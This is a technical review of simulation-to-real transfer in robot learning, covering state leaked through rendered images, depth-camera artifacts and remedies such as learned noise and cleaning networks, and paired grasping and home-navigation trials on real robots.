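Rendered images can reveal an object's identity when that identity is tied to a fixed colour. In a simulated cube-stacking environment from stable_worldmodel, a software library, the cubes take their colours from a fixed array, and an option shuffles the order of the cubes. If a task always started with the same colour, a policy could find the next cube by its colour, but this would not help it with identical grey parts. Developers may also choose colours to make a task solvable. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) adjusted colours, transparency and lighting in *OGBench*, a set of benchmark tasks, so that policies could work from images of 64 by 64 pixels.

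The pattern on a floor can reveal the robot's position. *VisualEnv* (2021) includes a task in which a virtual goalkeeper moves sideways to catch a ball. Its designers gave the field a non-repeating pattern and put a row of differently coloured columns at the far end "to avoid ambiguities". A policy can therefore work out the goalkeeper's position from a single image. On a floor of identical 50 cm tiles, by contrast, the pattern shows where the robot is within a tile but not which tile it is on, unless a wall or another landmark is in view.

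*Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (2019) reports that scans of real homes in the Matterport3D collection sometimes have holes in their surfaces. A simulated robot in the hall could see the kitchen through a hole in the wall and learn to look for the kitchen through it. *Habitat* (2019), a simulator for indoor navigation, rates scans from 0 (critical defects) to 5 (no holes), and its navigation challenge uses only those rated 4 or higher. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), researchers deleted 5% of the triangles in a scanned room, and a measure of how well results in simulation predicted results on a real robot fell by 23%. Damaged scans evidently make simulation less predictive, but this result does not show that any policy looked through the gaps.

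### Depth cameras that see through the robot

Papers on humanoid robots document the last route most clearly. According to *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), standard renderers for simulated depth leave out the robot's own body, so a downward-facing head camera would see through the arms and legs. If a forearm 0.3 m from the camera hides the edge of a step 1.1 m away, the simulator still returns 1.1 m, and the policy learns to place the robot's foot using a distance that the real camera cannot measure.

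On the robot, all three explanations of failure apply. The policy relied on a view that exists only in simulation, the arm hides the step from the camera, and the image contains a nearby surface that was absent from the training images. A policy with memory might still succeed by using an earlier view of the step, but only if training had required it to remember.

The remedy is to trace each ray against both the terrain and the robot, and keep the shorter distance:

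depth = min(t_terrain, t_body)

The robot's limbs move at every step, so updating their surfaces and the index used to search them would be slow. *RPL* (2026) leaves the mesh of each limb fixed in its own coordinates and moves the ray instead. *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* (2026) writes this as

raycast(TM, p, d) = raycast(M, T⁻¹p, R⁻¹d)

where M is the limb's mesh, T its position and orientation, R the rotation alone, and p and d the starting point and direction of the ray. Both sides give the same distance, but the right side changes only one point and one direction per ray. *SSR* (2026) uses the same method, and *DPL* (2025) also includes the robot's body in its simulated depth. *HIGenNTO* uses a simpler substitute that covers fixed blocks in the lower corners of the image, though these do not follow a swinging arm.

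All these projects put the body into the images before training the policies they deployed on their robots, so their results do not measure how much harm leaving it out would have done.

### Information hidden in translated images

Networks that repaint rendered images, as in *RoboRender*, could also hide information in them. CycleGAN, an image-translation network, learns from two unpaired collections of images. One half, F, turns an image x from the first collection into one that resembles those in the second, and the other half, G, turns it back. Training penalises the difference between G(F(x)) and x, which rewards F for preserving every detail of x, even details that don't belong in the new image.

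In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the second network restored every dot. The first network had stored the dots in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a JPEG. Smoother noise, spread over several pixels, had little effect.

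A translated training image could contain similar traces of the simulator's original image, such as the exact edge of a cup that the translation appears to have blurred. Real camera images would not contain them. Chu and colleagues trained no robot policies, however, so their experiment does not show that a policy would come to depend on such traces. G learned to read the hidden signal because it was trained together with F. A policy would have to learn to read the signal on its own, and would benefit only if the visible image lacked something useful.

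A developer could check whether a policy trained on translated images depends on a hidden signal by adding the same faint noise to its test images and to those of a policy trained on the original renderings. If only the first policy performs much worse, it may depend on such a signal. Retraining it with the noise would then show whether it can work without the signal.

### What a teacher may know

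A teacher policy can use privileged state without causing a leak, as long as the student's inputs contain only what the robot can measure. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, the expert policies receive a map of terrain heights, while the student receives a depth image, noisy motion readings and other data available on the robot. The student may copy actions that depend on the height map. But if the simulated depth image left out the robot's legs, it would show terrain that the legs should block from view, giving the student part of the map.

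Removing a leak from the images can also remove information the student needs. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control from images, includes recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze. The policy that controlled the robot had access to the positions of the robot and the target. The benchmark provides each view both with the target visible and with it hidden. When the target can appear anywhere, a student given only the views with the target hidden cannot determine where to go. It needs the goal in another form, such as coordinates or a written instruction.

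### An audit for leaked state

An audit starts with a list of everything the renderer draws: objects, markers, grids, text, selection outlines and the robot itself. The developer notes whether each item will also be in front of the real camera. The list should come from the images that the policy receives, because simulators often have a separate camera for human viewers. ManiSkill can display the sensor images directly. Robosuite, another simulator, has one switch for showing objects' visible surfaces in camera images and another for showing the simpler shapes used to compute collisions.

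The next step is to remove each suspicious item and compare the images before and after, pixel by pixel, because a visibility setting alone doesn't prove that the rendered image changed. In *Toggling visibility for prims*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an Isaac Lab user reports that objects stayed visible or invisible after the user tried to switch them.

The developer then retests the trained policy without the item. If success does not fall, the policy probably does not need it. If success falls, the policy may rely on the item or may only be reacting to an unfamiliar image, so the developer should train a second policy without the item, as Song and colleagues did with the scoreboard. If the second policy succeeds, the remaining images contain enough information for the task. Moving the marker to a false position, called a cue-conflict test, is more informative than deleting it.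 Saliency maps can suggest what to remove first, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) shows why they cannot replace these tests. In the game Amidar, enemies near the player appeared to have higher saliency, but when the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect.

The last step is to look for leaks that nobody listed. The developer trains a separate network to predict a hidden fact, such as the operator's command or the robot's position in the room, from the image alone, and tests it on new episodes. If the fact concerns a visible object, the developer must first hide that object. In ManiSkill's example, the cube starts at a random point within 10 cm of the centre along each of two axes. Always guessing the centre gives a typical error of 8.2 cm. If the network locates the hidden cube to within 1 cm, something else in the image must indicate its position, perhaps a target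 that the task always draws at the same distance from the cube.

This test should use only the first frame of each episode, because the arm soon moves towards the cube, and a real camera would also record that movement. If the network succeeds, the fact is available in the image, but it takes another removal test to establish that the policy uses it. If the network fails, a leak is less likely but still possible, since a larger network or more images might reveal a fainter cue.

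## Robot-arm trials of the same depth policy in simulation and on hardware

In the simulated ACT experiments, holes in the depth image hurt policies trained on complete depth far more than noise did, but nobody ran those policies on a robot. Other groups have run paired trials, in which the same trained policy attempts a task in simulation and then on a robot with a real depth camera. Policies trained on ground-truth depth did badly with the real camera, and several never succeeded. In response, some groups degraded the depth images used for training, while others improved the images from the real camera.

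### Grasping with exact, noisy and repaired depth

In *DiffuDepGrasp*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a Franka arm to pick up fruit, blocks and similar objects using depth images and joint angles, without colour. A teacher policy that had each object's exact pose produced about 1,200 successful grasps in simulation. Student policies learned to copy these grasps from three consecutive depth images. In the hardware trials, a fixed RealSense D455 camera covered a 40 by 30 cm area of the table, and a trial counted as a success if the arm lifted the object 40 cm without dropping it.

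The researchers trained several student policies on different versions of the depth images and tested these policies on the six kinds of object used in training and on six new ones.

| Depth in training | Depth on the robot | Simulation, training objects | Robot, training objects | Robot, all 12 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Raw | 91.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact plus procedural noise | Raw | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |
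| Exact | Raw, with holes filled | 91.3% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
| Estimated from colour | Estimated from colour | 83.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Learned noise, not grafted | Raw | not tested | 58.5% | 58.0% |
| Learned noise, grafted | Raw | not tested | 97.5% | 95.7% |

The first and third rows describe the same policy. It never succeeded with raw depth, but succeeded in nearly half of its trials once OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, had filled the holes in each image. With the holes filled, it succeeded in 90% of banana trials on the robot, compared with 78.7% in simulation. The arm, gripper and friction were the same in both robot tests, so they cannot explain why the policy always failed with bananas when given raw depth.

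Missing information cannot explain the zeros either. The policy in the last row received the same raw depth from the same camera and succeeded in 95.7% of trials, so the D455's depth images contained enough information for grasping these objects. The remaining explanations are reliance on artifacts and unfamiliar input. Zhou and colleagues do not describe what the arm did in the failed trials, and that description might have helped to distinguish between the two.

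The zero success rates are worse than the results in the ACT experiments, where policies trained on complete depth still succeeded in 42% to 62% of attempts when the depth images had holes at the camera's own rate. The ACT policies also had colour images, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave their policies only depth, so they had no other images to use when the depth image degraded.

The simulated tests covered a wider range of starting positions than the real ones. Zhou and colleagues say this is why their best policy did better on the robot than its teacher did in simulation. They also report running 20 real trials per object, but some of their success rates, such as 17.5% and 81.7%, are impossible with 20 trials. Neither discrepancy could produce a gap as large as the one between 0% and 95.7%.

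The failure of procedural noise is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues, who took the idea from an earlier grasping system called DextrAH-G, do not list what their version contained. If the noise only shifted distances, the policy encountered holes in its depth images only once it ran on the robot. Its score of zero would then be expected from the simulated hole experiments, and would match the failure of the *StereoEngine* policies, whose training noise only moved points. If the noise also deleted pixels, the zero would suggest that training with scattered missing pixels does not prepare a policy for the larger, connected holes of a real camera.

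A measure of image similarity did not predict which policy would work. Zhou and colleagues calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. The distance between training and deployment images was nearly the same for procedural noise (242.15) and hole filling (241.67), but one policy scored 0% and the other 46.5%.

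### Grafting learned noise onto exact depth

The most successful policy in this comparison was trained on depth images with artificial holes that imitated those in the D455's images. To produce these images, Zhou and colleagues recorded colour and raw depth in 80 sequences of the robot handling six objects. They did not need to know the objects' true positions or build a matching simulated scene for each recording.

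They first ran the colour video through Video Depth Anything, a network that estimates depth from video. Its output c is smooth and has no holes, but it gives only relative depth, so it shows which surfaces are nearer without giving distances in metres. They then trained a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing random noise in many small steps. During training, they added random noise ε to a real depth image and asked the network to predict ε from the corrupted image d_k, the clean map c and the step number k. Training minimises

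average of ‖ε − ε_θ(d_k, c, k)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. After training, the model can start from pure random noise and a clean map of a simulated scene, and produce a depth image with holes and ragged edges where the D455 would probably have them.

These generated images look realistic but get distances wrong. The researchers therefore kept only the defects. They built a mask M that equals 1 where the generated image shows an artifact such as a hole and 0 elsewhere, and combined the two images pixel by pixel:

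d_final = d_sim × (1 − M) + d_pred × M

Suppose that at one point on a pear, the simulator's exact depth, d_sim, is 605 mm and the generated depth, d_pred, is 618 mm, with no sign of an artifact. The final image keeps 605 mm. If the generated image has a hole at the next pixel, the final image has a hole there too.

Without this grafting step, success on the robot fell from 95.7% to 58.0%. The generated images resembled real depth about as closely without it, so their distance errors probably caused the drop. An error that shifts a whole surface does not average out, unlike the independent pixel noise that the ACT policies tolerated.

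The grafted images also narrow down which artifact mattered. Outside the masked areas, the training depth was still exact, yet the policy transferred to a noisy camera. Evidently, learning from exact distances did no harm here, as in the ACT experiments, but learning from images without holes or damaged edges did.

The method mainly reproduces holes caused by an object's material, and Zhou and colleagues leave the distorted distances around transparent objects to future work. Their policy did worst on the lemon, at 65%, which they attribute to its smooth surface and tendency to roll.

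### Cleaning the real depth instead

Liu and colleagues trained the policy on exact simulated depth and put a network, which they call a camera depth model, between the real camera and the policy. They trained a separate model for each of several cameras.

Training pairs were hard to find because a real camera does not supply the correct depth alongside its faulty reading. The researchers mounted seven cameras on one frame and recorded more than 17,000 images with each, in kitchens, bedrooms, markets and other places. They used these recordings to train two networks per camera to imitate its faults. One predicts from a colour image which pixels the camera will leave empty, and the other predicts the distances it will output, including its errors.

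They then applied both networks to more than 280,000 simulated images whose exact depth they knew. The simulated wrong distances tended to drift from the correct scale, so they used a filter that pulls the distances back towards the true values while keeping the shape of the errors. This gave them faulty and exact depth for the same scenes. They trained the cleaning network to recover the exact depth from the faulty depth and the colour image, with an extra penalty for blurred edges.

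The team tested the approach on a UR5 arm with two cameras, the D435 stereo camera and the L515, which times laser light. In the kitchen task, the arm had to put a bowl into a microwave and close the door. In the canteen task, it had to put a fork in a box, pick up a plate, tip the rubbish off it into a second box and put the plate in the first box. The table shows how often the arm completed selected stages and each whole task.

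| Depth given to the policy | Bowl picked up | Kitchen task | Fork picked up | Plate picked up | Canteen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, D435 view | 43/50 | 30/50 | 40/50 | 47/50 | 21/50 |
| D435, raw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| D435, cleaned by D435 network | 29/30 | 26/30 | 30/30 | 15/30 | 14/30 |
| D435, cleaned by L515 network | 29/30 | 14/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Simulated, L515 view | 43/50 | 32/50 | 40/50 | 46/50 | 20/50 |
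| L515, raw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| L515, cleaned by D435 network | 22/30 | 9/30 | 13/30 | 11/30 | 9/30 |
| L515, cleaned by L515 network | 25/30 | 18/30 | 24/30 | 22/30 | 22/30 |

With raw depth, the arm completed no stage of either task with either camera. With the matching cleaning network, it did about as well as in simulation or better. The comparison with simulation is loose because the simulated objects started in a wider range of positions, some very difficult. With PromptDA or PriorDA, two existing networks for completing depth images, the arm finished at most 7 of 30 trials in any combination of task and camera.

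The thin plate was still the hardest object to pick up with the D435. Even with the matching network, the arm picked it up in only 15 of 30 real attempts, compared with 47 of 50 in simulation. With the L515's network on the D435, the arm never picked it up, even though that network's average depth error on a public set of D435 images was about 30% lower than that of the D435's own network. Average error over an image is a poor measure of the error on a plate that covers a small part of the image and stands only slightly above the table.

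### Reading the zeros

Liu and colleagues also trained policies only on real depth data, so the policies could not have learned to rely on rendered images. They recorded 50 demonstrations per task by steering the arm, then trained and tested one policy on raw D435 depth and another on cleaned depth.

| Stage | Raw depth in training and testing | Cleaned depth in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
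| Pick up toothpaste | 0/15 | 10/15 |
| Put toothpaste in cup | 0/15 | 6/15 |
| Pick up bowl | 6/15 | 11/15 |
| Stack bowl | 3/15 | 9/15 |

The toothpaste result suggests that the raw depth images lacked information the policy needed. The policy never picked up the tube using raw depth, even though the training and test images came from the same camera and had the same kind of defects. However, 50 demonstrations may be too few for a network to learn to handle heavy noise. The cleaned depth also contained information that the raw depth did not, because the cleaning network used the colour image and what it had learned from its own large training set.

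In the canteen task, the metal fork does not appear in the raw depth of either camera, and in the D435's data it merges with the plate. A policy that receives only this depth cannot see where the fork is, however it was trained. The cleaning network had to infer the fork from the colour image, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its reconstruction was inaccurate. It was still good enough for the arm to pick up the fork in all 30 trials with the D435.

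A policy trained on real raw depth picked up a bowl in 6 of 15 trials, although the tests included four bowl sizes absent from its training. The kitchen policy, trained on exact simulated depth, picked up its bowl in 0 of 30 trials with raw depth from the same camera model, the D435. The bowls and scenes differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the D435 records enough of a bowl for an occasional grasp. If so, missing information does not fully explain the kitchen policy's failure.

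The scores of zero therefore probably have different causes. The raw depth was sufficient for Zhou and colleagues' fruit, so the fault lay in the training. It was insufficient for the fork, and even a policy trained on perfectly realistic holes would have failed unless it could infer the fork's position from its surroundings. Liu and colleagues describe the camera's defects in detail but not the arm's movements in these trials, so readers cannot tell whether the arm reached for the wrong place or did not reach at all.

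### Learned noise for policies that also receive colour

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealD²iff*, trained four existing types of policy on colour and depth together. Each policy learned to pick up a cube, place a banana, put a can on a plate and stack cubes, with 900 simulated demonstrations per task. The researchers then ran each policy 30 times per task on a real Franka arm with a D435 camera. The table gives totals across the four tasks.

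| Policy | Simulation, exact depth | Robot, trained on exact depth | Robot, trained on learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 100/120 | 18/120 | 94/120 |
| PPT | 108/120 | 52/120 | 107/120 |
| CAGE | 105/120 | 35/120 | 101/120 |
| RISE | 103/120 | 39/120 | 105/120 |

None of the policies trained on exact depth dropped to zero overall, perhaps because they also used colour or because the objects in the tasks were easy to measure. After training with learned noise, every policy came close to its score in simulation with the same camera, so the camera had recorded enough information for these tasks.

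Their generator, like Zhou and colleagues', is a diffusion model, but it works in two stages and predicts how real depth differs from simulated depth:

D_final = D_sim + Δ_coarse + Δ_fine

Δ_coarse contains distortions over large areas, such as a surface that appears too near or slightly bent. To train the first stage, which produces Δ_coarse, Liang and colleagues filter fine detail out of the measured differences, which keeps the network from concentrating on random speckle. The first stage also marks the 8 by 8 pixel blocks where its output still looks unlike real depth. The second stage adds jitter and errors at edges and reflections, and the marked blocks have three times the weight of the others in its training.

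The generator learns from public data, including the recordings by Liu and colleagues, which have no exact depth. Liang and colleagues therefore used the accompanying cleaning networks to produce the clean half of each pair. As a result, the generator may learn some of those networks' mistakes along with the camera's.

In a separate comparison on stacking cubes, the success rate on the real robot was 25% with no added noise, 52% with Gaussian noise (independent random errors), 58% with Perlin noise (smooth, cloud-like errors) and 92% with the learned noise. The 92% does not fit the paper's main results, where the four policies stacked cubes in 20 to 24 of 30 real trials (67% to 80%) and in no more than 25 of 30 (83%) in simulation. The main text does not explain the difference, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

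Simple noise doubled success here, whereas procedural noise did not help Zhou and colleagues' depth-only policy. Colour may explain the difference, but this is a guess, because Liang and colleagues did not test whether their policies had come to rely more on it. In the earlier example of a gripper that estimates its distance from two cues, training with 3 mm of depth noise left the weight on depth at 0.98. With 60 mm of noise, the best weight would be 400/(400 + 3,600) = 0.1. If 16% of the depth readings then became holes, the error would be about 22 mm, compared with 117 mm after training with 3 mm of noise. Large random errors in training can thus protect a policy against holes it has never seen by teaching it to rely on colour, which a depth-only policy cannot do.

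### Simulating the camera's physics

Engineers can simulate how a camera's errors arise instead of learning the errors from recordings. Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for active stereo cameras, starting with the objects' materials. They place a model of an object in the same pose as the real one, compare rendered images with photographs in visible and infrared light, and adjust material properties such as roughness until the images match.

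The simulator then projects the camera's infrared dot pattern into the scene and traces how the light reflects, scatters or passes through each surface. It renders the images that the left and right infrared cameras would receive, adds sensor noise to both, and runs a stereo matching algorithm like those used in real cameras. If a simulated glass lets the dots through, the matching fails on the glass for the same reason as in a real camera, so nobody has to specify where depth values should be missing.

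Ray tracing and matching would normally be too slow for robot training. The simulator therefore follows only a few light paths per pixel and denoises the result with a trained network, so it can produce hundreds of infrared images per second. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a stereo matcher for graphics processors that processes more than 200 image pairs per second, compared with barely one on ordinary processors. They report that grasping policies trained in this simulator worked on a real robot without further training.

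The pipeline ignores background light, on the assumption that indoor scenes contain little infrared at the projector's wavelength. That assumption would fail for a robot working beside a sunny window.

### What the remedies cost, and when each can work

| Remedy | Needed beforehand | Extra work on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Grafted noise (Zhou and colleagues) | 80 recordings from the robot's camera | None |
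| Two-stage learned noise (Liang and colleagues) | Pairs of clean and noisy depth images | None |
| Cleaning network (Liu and colleagues) | Over 17,000 images per camera and 280,000 simulated ones | A colour image and about 0.15 s per frame |
| Physical simulation (Zhang and colleagues) | Shapes and materials of the objects, and a model of the camera | None |

The cleaning delay is the total on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and limits the policy to between six and seven new images per second. Zhou and colleagues ran their grasping policy ten times per second, so cleaning would need a faster network to fit into each 0.1 s cycle. But a team that changes cameras can keep a policy trained on exact depth and replace only the cleaning network. Liu and colleagues have released networks for five cameras, so teams that use one of these cameras can skip the data collection.

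Researchers disagree about whether to add noise to simulated depth images or clean up real ones. Liu and colleagues call camera simulation and added noise a last resort, because both may destroy geometric detail that precise manipulation needs. Zhang and colleagues object that networks for completing depth images can introduce new errors and slow the robot down. Liang and colleagues add that a policy trained on idealised depth stays vulnerable to any noise the cleaning misses. Researchers also disagree about how to generate the noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that learned generators ignore how light travels, so they cannot produce the right errors for each material. Zhou and colleagues reply that physical models miss some artifacts and are tied to particular simulators.

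No trial has compared a strong cleaning network with a strong noise generator on the same robot. Zhou and colleagues compared their generator with OpenCV's hole filling, a cleaning method that does not use the colour image. The results so far suggest that the choice depends on what the raw depth contains. If the camera measures most of an object, as it did with the fruit, training with realistic holes is enough and adds no delay. If it misses the object altogether, as with the fork, the policy needs another source of information. The policy can receive the colour image itself, or a cleaning network can use that image to fill in the missing depth.

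### A small loss with a five-fingered hand

In *Morphometric Imitation*, Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller difference between simulation and hardware. They trained a five-fingered hand on a KUKA arm to pick up ten kinds of object, with one policy for each kind. Average success was 93.75% in simulation and 89.33% (268 of 300 trials) on the robot. The real trials used three different objects of each kind.

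Their policies learned from altered simulated depth. Each received a cloud of 512 points, computed from one depth camera after an algorithm had removed the table's surface. On the robot, the camera was an L515, the model whose raw depth gave Liu and colleagues only zeros. During training, the researchers replaced some of the points with false ones that imitated leftover patches of table and stray readings from cables. The policy therefore had to work with fewer points on the hand and object, and their number varied.

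Using point clouds as input may also have helped, because a missing reading leaves no point instead of a false distance of zero. Sadjadpour and colleagues attribute the policies' tolerance of incomplete data to the false points, but they did not train a policy without them, so the separate contributions of the point cloud, the table removal and the false points are unknown.

The L515 returned incomplete depth for dark objects. It captured only a few scattered points on a small torch, which the hand still picked up in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 for a large torch. The sensor returned no depth from the wine glasses, so the researchers put ping-pong balls in them, and the policy then succeeded in 28 of 30 trials. This shows that the policy could infer a grasp from a visible part of the object's contents, but not that it could grasp an empty glass, which would give it no depth data.

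Sadjadpour and colleagues describe their failures in more detail than the other groups. The hand never struck the table hard. In some trials the policy got the object's position wrong, and these errors clustered by position. Of the 29 failures on a three-by-three grid of test positions, 22 occurred in the row nearest the robot, where success was 76%, compared with 98% in the middle row. Randomly missing depth readings would not obviously produce that pattern. In other trials, with the thickest of the three alarm clocks, the hand reached the right place but had not opened far enough and pushed the clock away.

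Success rates for some objects changed more than the average did. Success with cubes rose from 77% in simulation to 87% on the robot, probably because the real cubes varied less than the simulated ones. Success with rings fell from 97% to 80%. All six ring failures on the robot involved rolls of tape, which are much thinner than the bagel-shaped ring used in training, so the unfamiliar shape is a plausible cause. But all six also happened in the row nearest the robot, where the hand did worst with other objects too.

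## Home-navigation trials and the effect of perfect segmentation

A robot that searches a house for a toilet must explore rooms it has never seen and recognise the toilet when it appears, whereas a robot arm at a table usually has its target in view from the start. The searching robot can therefore fail by mislabelling objects as well as by misjudging distances. Until the early 2020s, researchers tested such navigation systems mostly in simulation. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three of them in six homes for which the robot had no map.

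In each episode, the robot received the name of a kind of object to find: chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step, it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 1 m of such an object, and failed if it stopped elsewhere, ran out of steps or collided more than 20 times. The robot, a Hello Robot Stretch, had a RealSense D435i colour and depth camera and a laser scanner, which it used only to track its position and avoid collisions.

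### Modular and end-to-end navigation

A modular system divides the job into parts that engineers can train and replace separately. In this study, a recognition network trained on real photographs labelled the objects in each colour image. The system used the depth image to place those labels in space and then flattened them into a floor map of 5 cm squares, which showed obstacles, explored areas and the objects found so far. Every 25 steps, a second network chose where to search next. This network was trained in simulation, but it took the map as input instead of an image. An ordinary path planner worked out each move, and once the target appeared on the map, the robot headed for it.

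The classical system was the same except that it always headed for the nearest unexplored area, whatever the target.

The end-to-end system was a single policy that turned the colour image, the depth image and a segmentation map directly into the next move. A recurrent layer gave it memory from one step to the next. The policy learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in the Habitat simulator, and most versions then had 150 million steps of reinforcement learning. It needed a recognition network to produce the segmentation map, and replacing that network meant retraining the policy.

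| System | Simulation, 1,093 episodes | Six homes, 60 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end system did worst in every home. Missing information cannot explain this, because the other two systems found most of the objects with the same camera.

The drop from 77% to 23% is misleading because the two figures belong to different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four end-to-end policies. Policy 1 scored 77% in simulation, but they tested policy 4 in the six homes, and it had scored 48% in simulation. Policy 4's score therefore fell by 25 points rather than 54.

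The robot also had a limit of 200 steps in the homes instead of 500. According to the paper's list of episodes, eight of the 46 end-to-end failures reached the limit without exceeding 20 collisions. If all eight had succeeded with more time, the success rate would have been 37%, still below 48%.

The simulator counted only 733 of the modular system's 1,093 episodes as successes, or 67%. The researchers raised this to 81% by adding 157 episodes in which the robot reached a suitable object that nobody had labelled in the scan. They identified these episodes in a separate run with true labels and a limit of 2,000 steps, so the 81% is an estimate. The paper describes this correction only for the modular system, so that system's simulation score may not be comparable with the end-to-end score.

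### Four policies whose ranking reversed

To choose an end-to-end policy for the homes, Gervet and colleagues scanned one home and ran the same ten episodes in the real home and its simulated copy.

| Policy | Camera settings in training | Recognition network adapted to | Training method | Simulation benchmark | Simulated copy | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 8/10 | 0/10 |
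| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 7/10 | 0/10 |
| 3 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| 4 | Robot's | Real images | Imitation only | 48% | 5/10 | 3/10 |

Policy 2 was trained with the robot's narrower field of view, 42 degrees instead of 79. This made the task slightly harder in simulation, and the policy never succeeded in the real home.

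Policy 3 replaced the original recognition network, which its developers had trained on real images and then adapted to simulated ones. The researchers used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and outlining objects, to measure how well such networks transfer between simulated and real images. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on such images but 0.10 on real ones, so policies 1 and 2 probably received many wrong labels on the robot. The score of a network trained on real images fell from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 on simulated ones, which helps to explain why policy 3 did worse in simulation.

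Policy 4, which left out reinforcement learning, lost another 13 points in simulation but had two more successes in the real home. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can fit a policy too closely to the simulator. In the robot-arm study by Jin and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning greatly improved success on the real robot.

The simulation scores are reliable because each comes from about a thousand episodes, but ten real episodes provide little evidence about small differences. A policy with no successes in ten could have a true success rate as high as 31%, and one with three successes could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If policies 1 and 4 were equally good, policy 4 would still get all three of their combined successes about one time in ten.

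The order of all four policies is somewhat better supported. If the four real successes had fallen at random among the 40 attempts, a reversal at least this complete would occur about 1.5% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, although all the policies faced the same ten tasks and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each policy. A 29-point lead in simulation brought no visible benefit on the robot, but the trial does not establish that each change, including the removal of reinforcement learning, helped.

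The paper also reports a correlation between simulated and real outcomes for each policy, rising from 0.20 for policy 1 to 0.60 for policy 4. But a correlation is undefined when every real episode fails, as happened with policies 1 and 2. Their values, 0.20 and 0.30, equal the share of episodes with the same outcome in simulation and in the real home, so they give no information beyond the success rates.

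### What went wrong in the homes

Besides collisions, Gervet and colleagues describe two typical failures of the end-to-end policy. Sometimes it detected the target but did not stop. In one episode, the robot turned back towards the living room after the toilet came into view. At other times it kept returning to the same places, such as a kitchen it had already searched for a television. Earlier work had also found the failure to stop in simulation, so that failure alone does not show that the policy has trouble with real images.

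The list of episodes suggests that the robot also often stopped in the wrong place. Of the 46 failures, 18 involved more than 20 collisions and eight ran out of steps. The other 20 ended early with fewer collisions, presumably because the robot stopped too far from any target.

The modular system failed only six times, and five of those failures came from the depth camera. In three, noise in the depth image corrupted the map. For example, when the robot approached a doorway at an angle, false points could fill the opening on the map, and the planner then treated the room behind it as unreachable. The other two involved reflections on television screens. A reflection can make the measured distance exceed the camera's range, so the television never appears on the map. A mirror can make a second bed appear where there is only a wall, and a mirror caused one of the classical system's failures.

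None of the modular system's failures in the homes came from wrong labels, but in simulation wrong labels were the largest cause. They caused failure in 10.1% of simulated episodes, compared with 5.5% for faults in the simulator's map of walkable floor and 3.0% for poor exploration. The simulated homes came from 3D scans, which distort some objects so much that a recognition network trained on photographs no longer identifies them. Depth caused no failures in simulation because the simulated depth was perfect. Simulation thus made mapping easier than in real homes but recognition harder, which explains how the modular system could do better in real homes.

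Adding noise to the simulated depth did not improve the end-to-end policy. The researchers had no noise model for their own camera, so they trained with a general one from Habitat, and the policy did worse on the robot. Procedural noise had also failed to help Zhou and colleagues' grasping policy.

Min, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Object Goal Navigation with In-Situ Finetuning*, found a different mix of failures with another modular system. Their robot succeeded in 12 of 18 tasks in three rented homes. Four of the six failures came from misrecognised objects, such as a white couch labelled as a bed. One came from misaligned depth and labels, and one from the robot losing track of its position. This robot had mapped each home's obstacles in advance, so a noisy depth image was less likely to make a doorway look blocked on its map.

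### Testing for dependence on perfect labels

A policy trained on a simulator's true labels might rely on them too heavily and do badly with the labels that a recognition network predicts. A drop in performance with predicted labels is not enough to show this, since worse labels would hurt any policy. The experimenter also needs a policy trained on predicted labels for comparison. If training on true labels causes dependence, the performance of the policy trained on them should fall more than the other's when the labels get worse.

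*NaviScale* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a map-based system. The system's network takes the robot's partial floor map and predicts what the unexplored part contains, so that a robot searching for a bed can head for a likely bedroom. To make training maps, the researchers filled the rooms in 24,000 floorplans of real homes with objects from scanned rooms of the same type. They used eight combinations of scanned rooms per floorplan, which gave 192,000 maps. The table shows success rates in simulated searches of scanned homes not used in training.

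| Labels in training | True labels in testing | Predicted labels in testing |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70.9% | 64.3% |
| Predicted | 70.7% | 64.2% |

Using predicted labels in testing lowered performance by 6.6 points after training on true labels and by 6.5 points after training on predicted ones. The 0.1-point difference is the estimated effect of dependence and is far too small to distinguish from zero. The network's predictions of the target's location also stayed about equally accurate, with an average error between 0.89 and 0.92 m. Lan and colleagues infer that the robot performs worse mainly because it fails to recognise the target when it sees it. Changing the labels used to train the map predictor cannot correct that failure.

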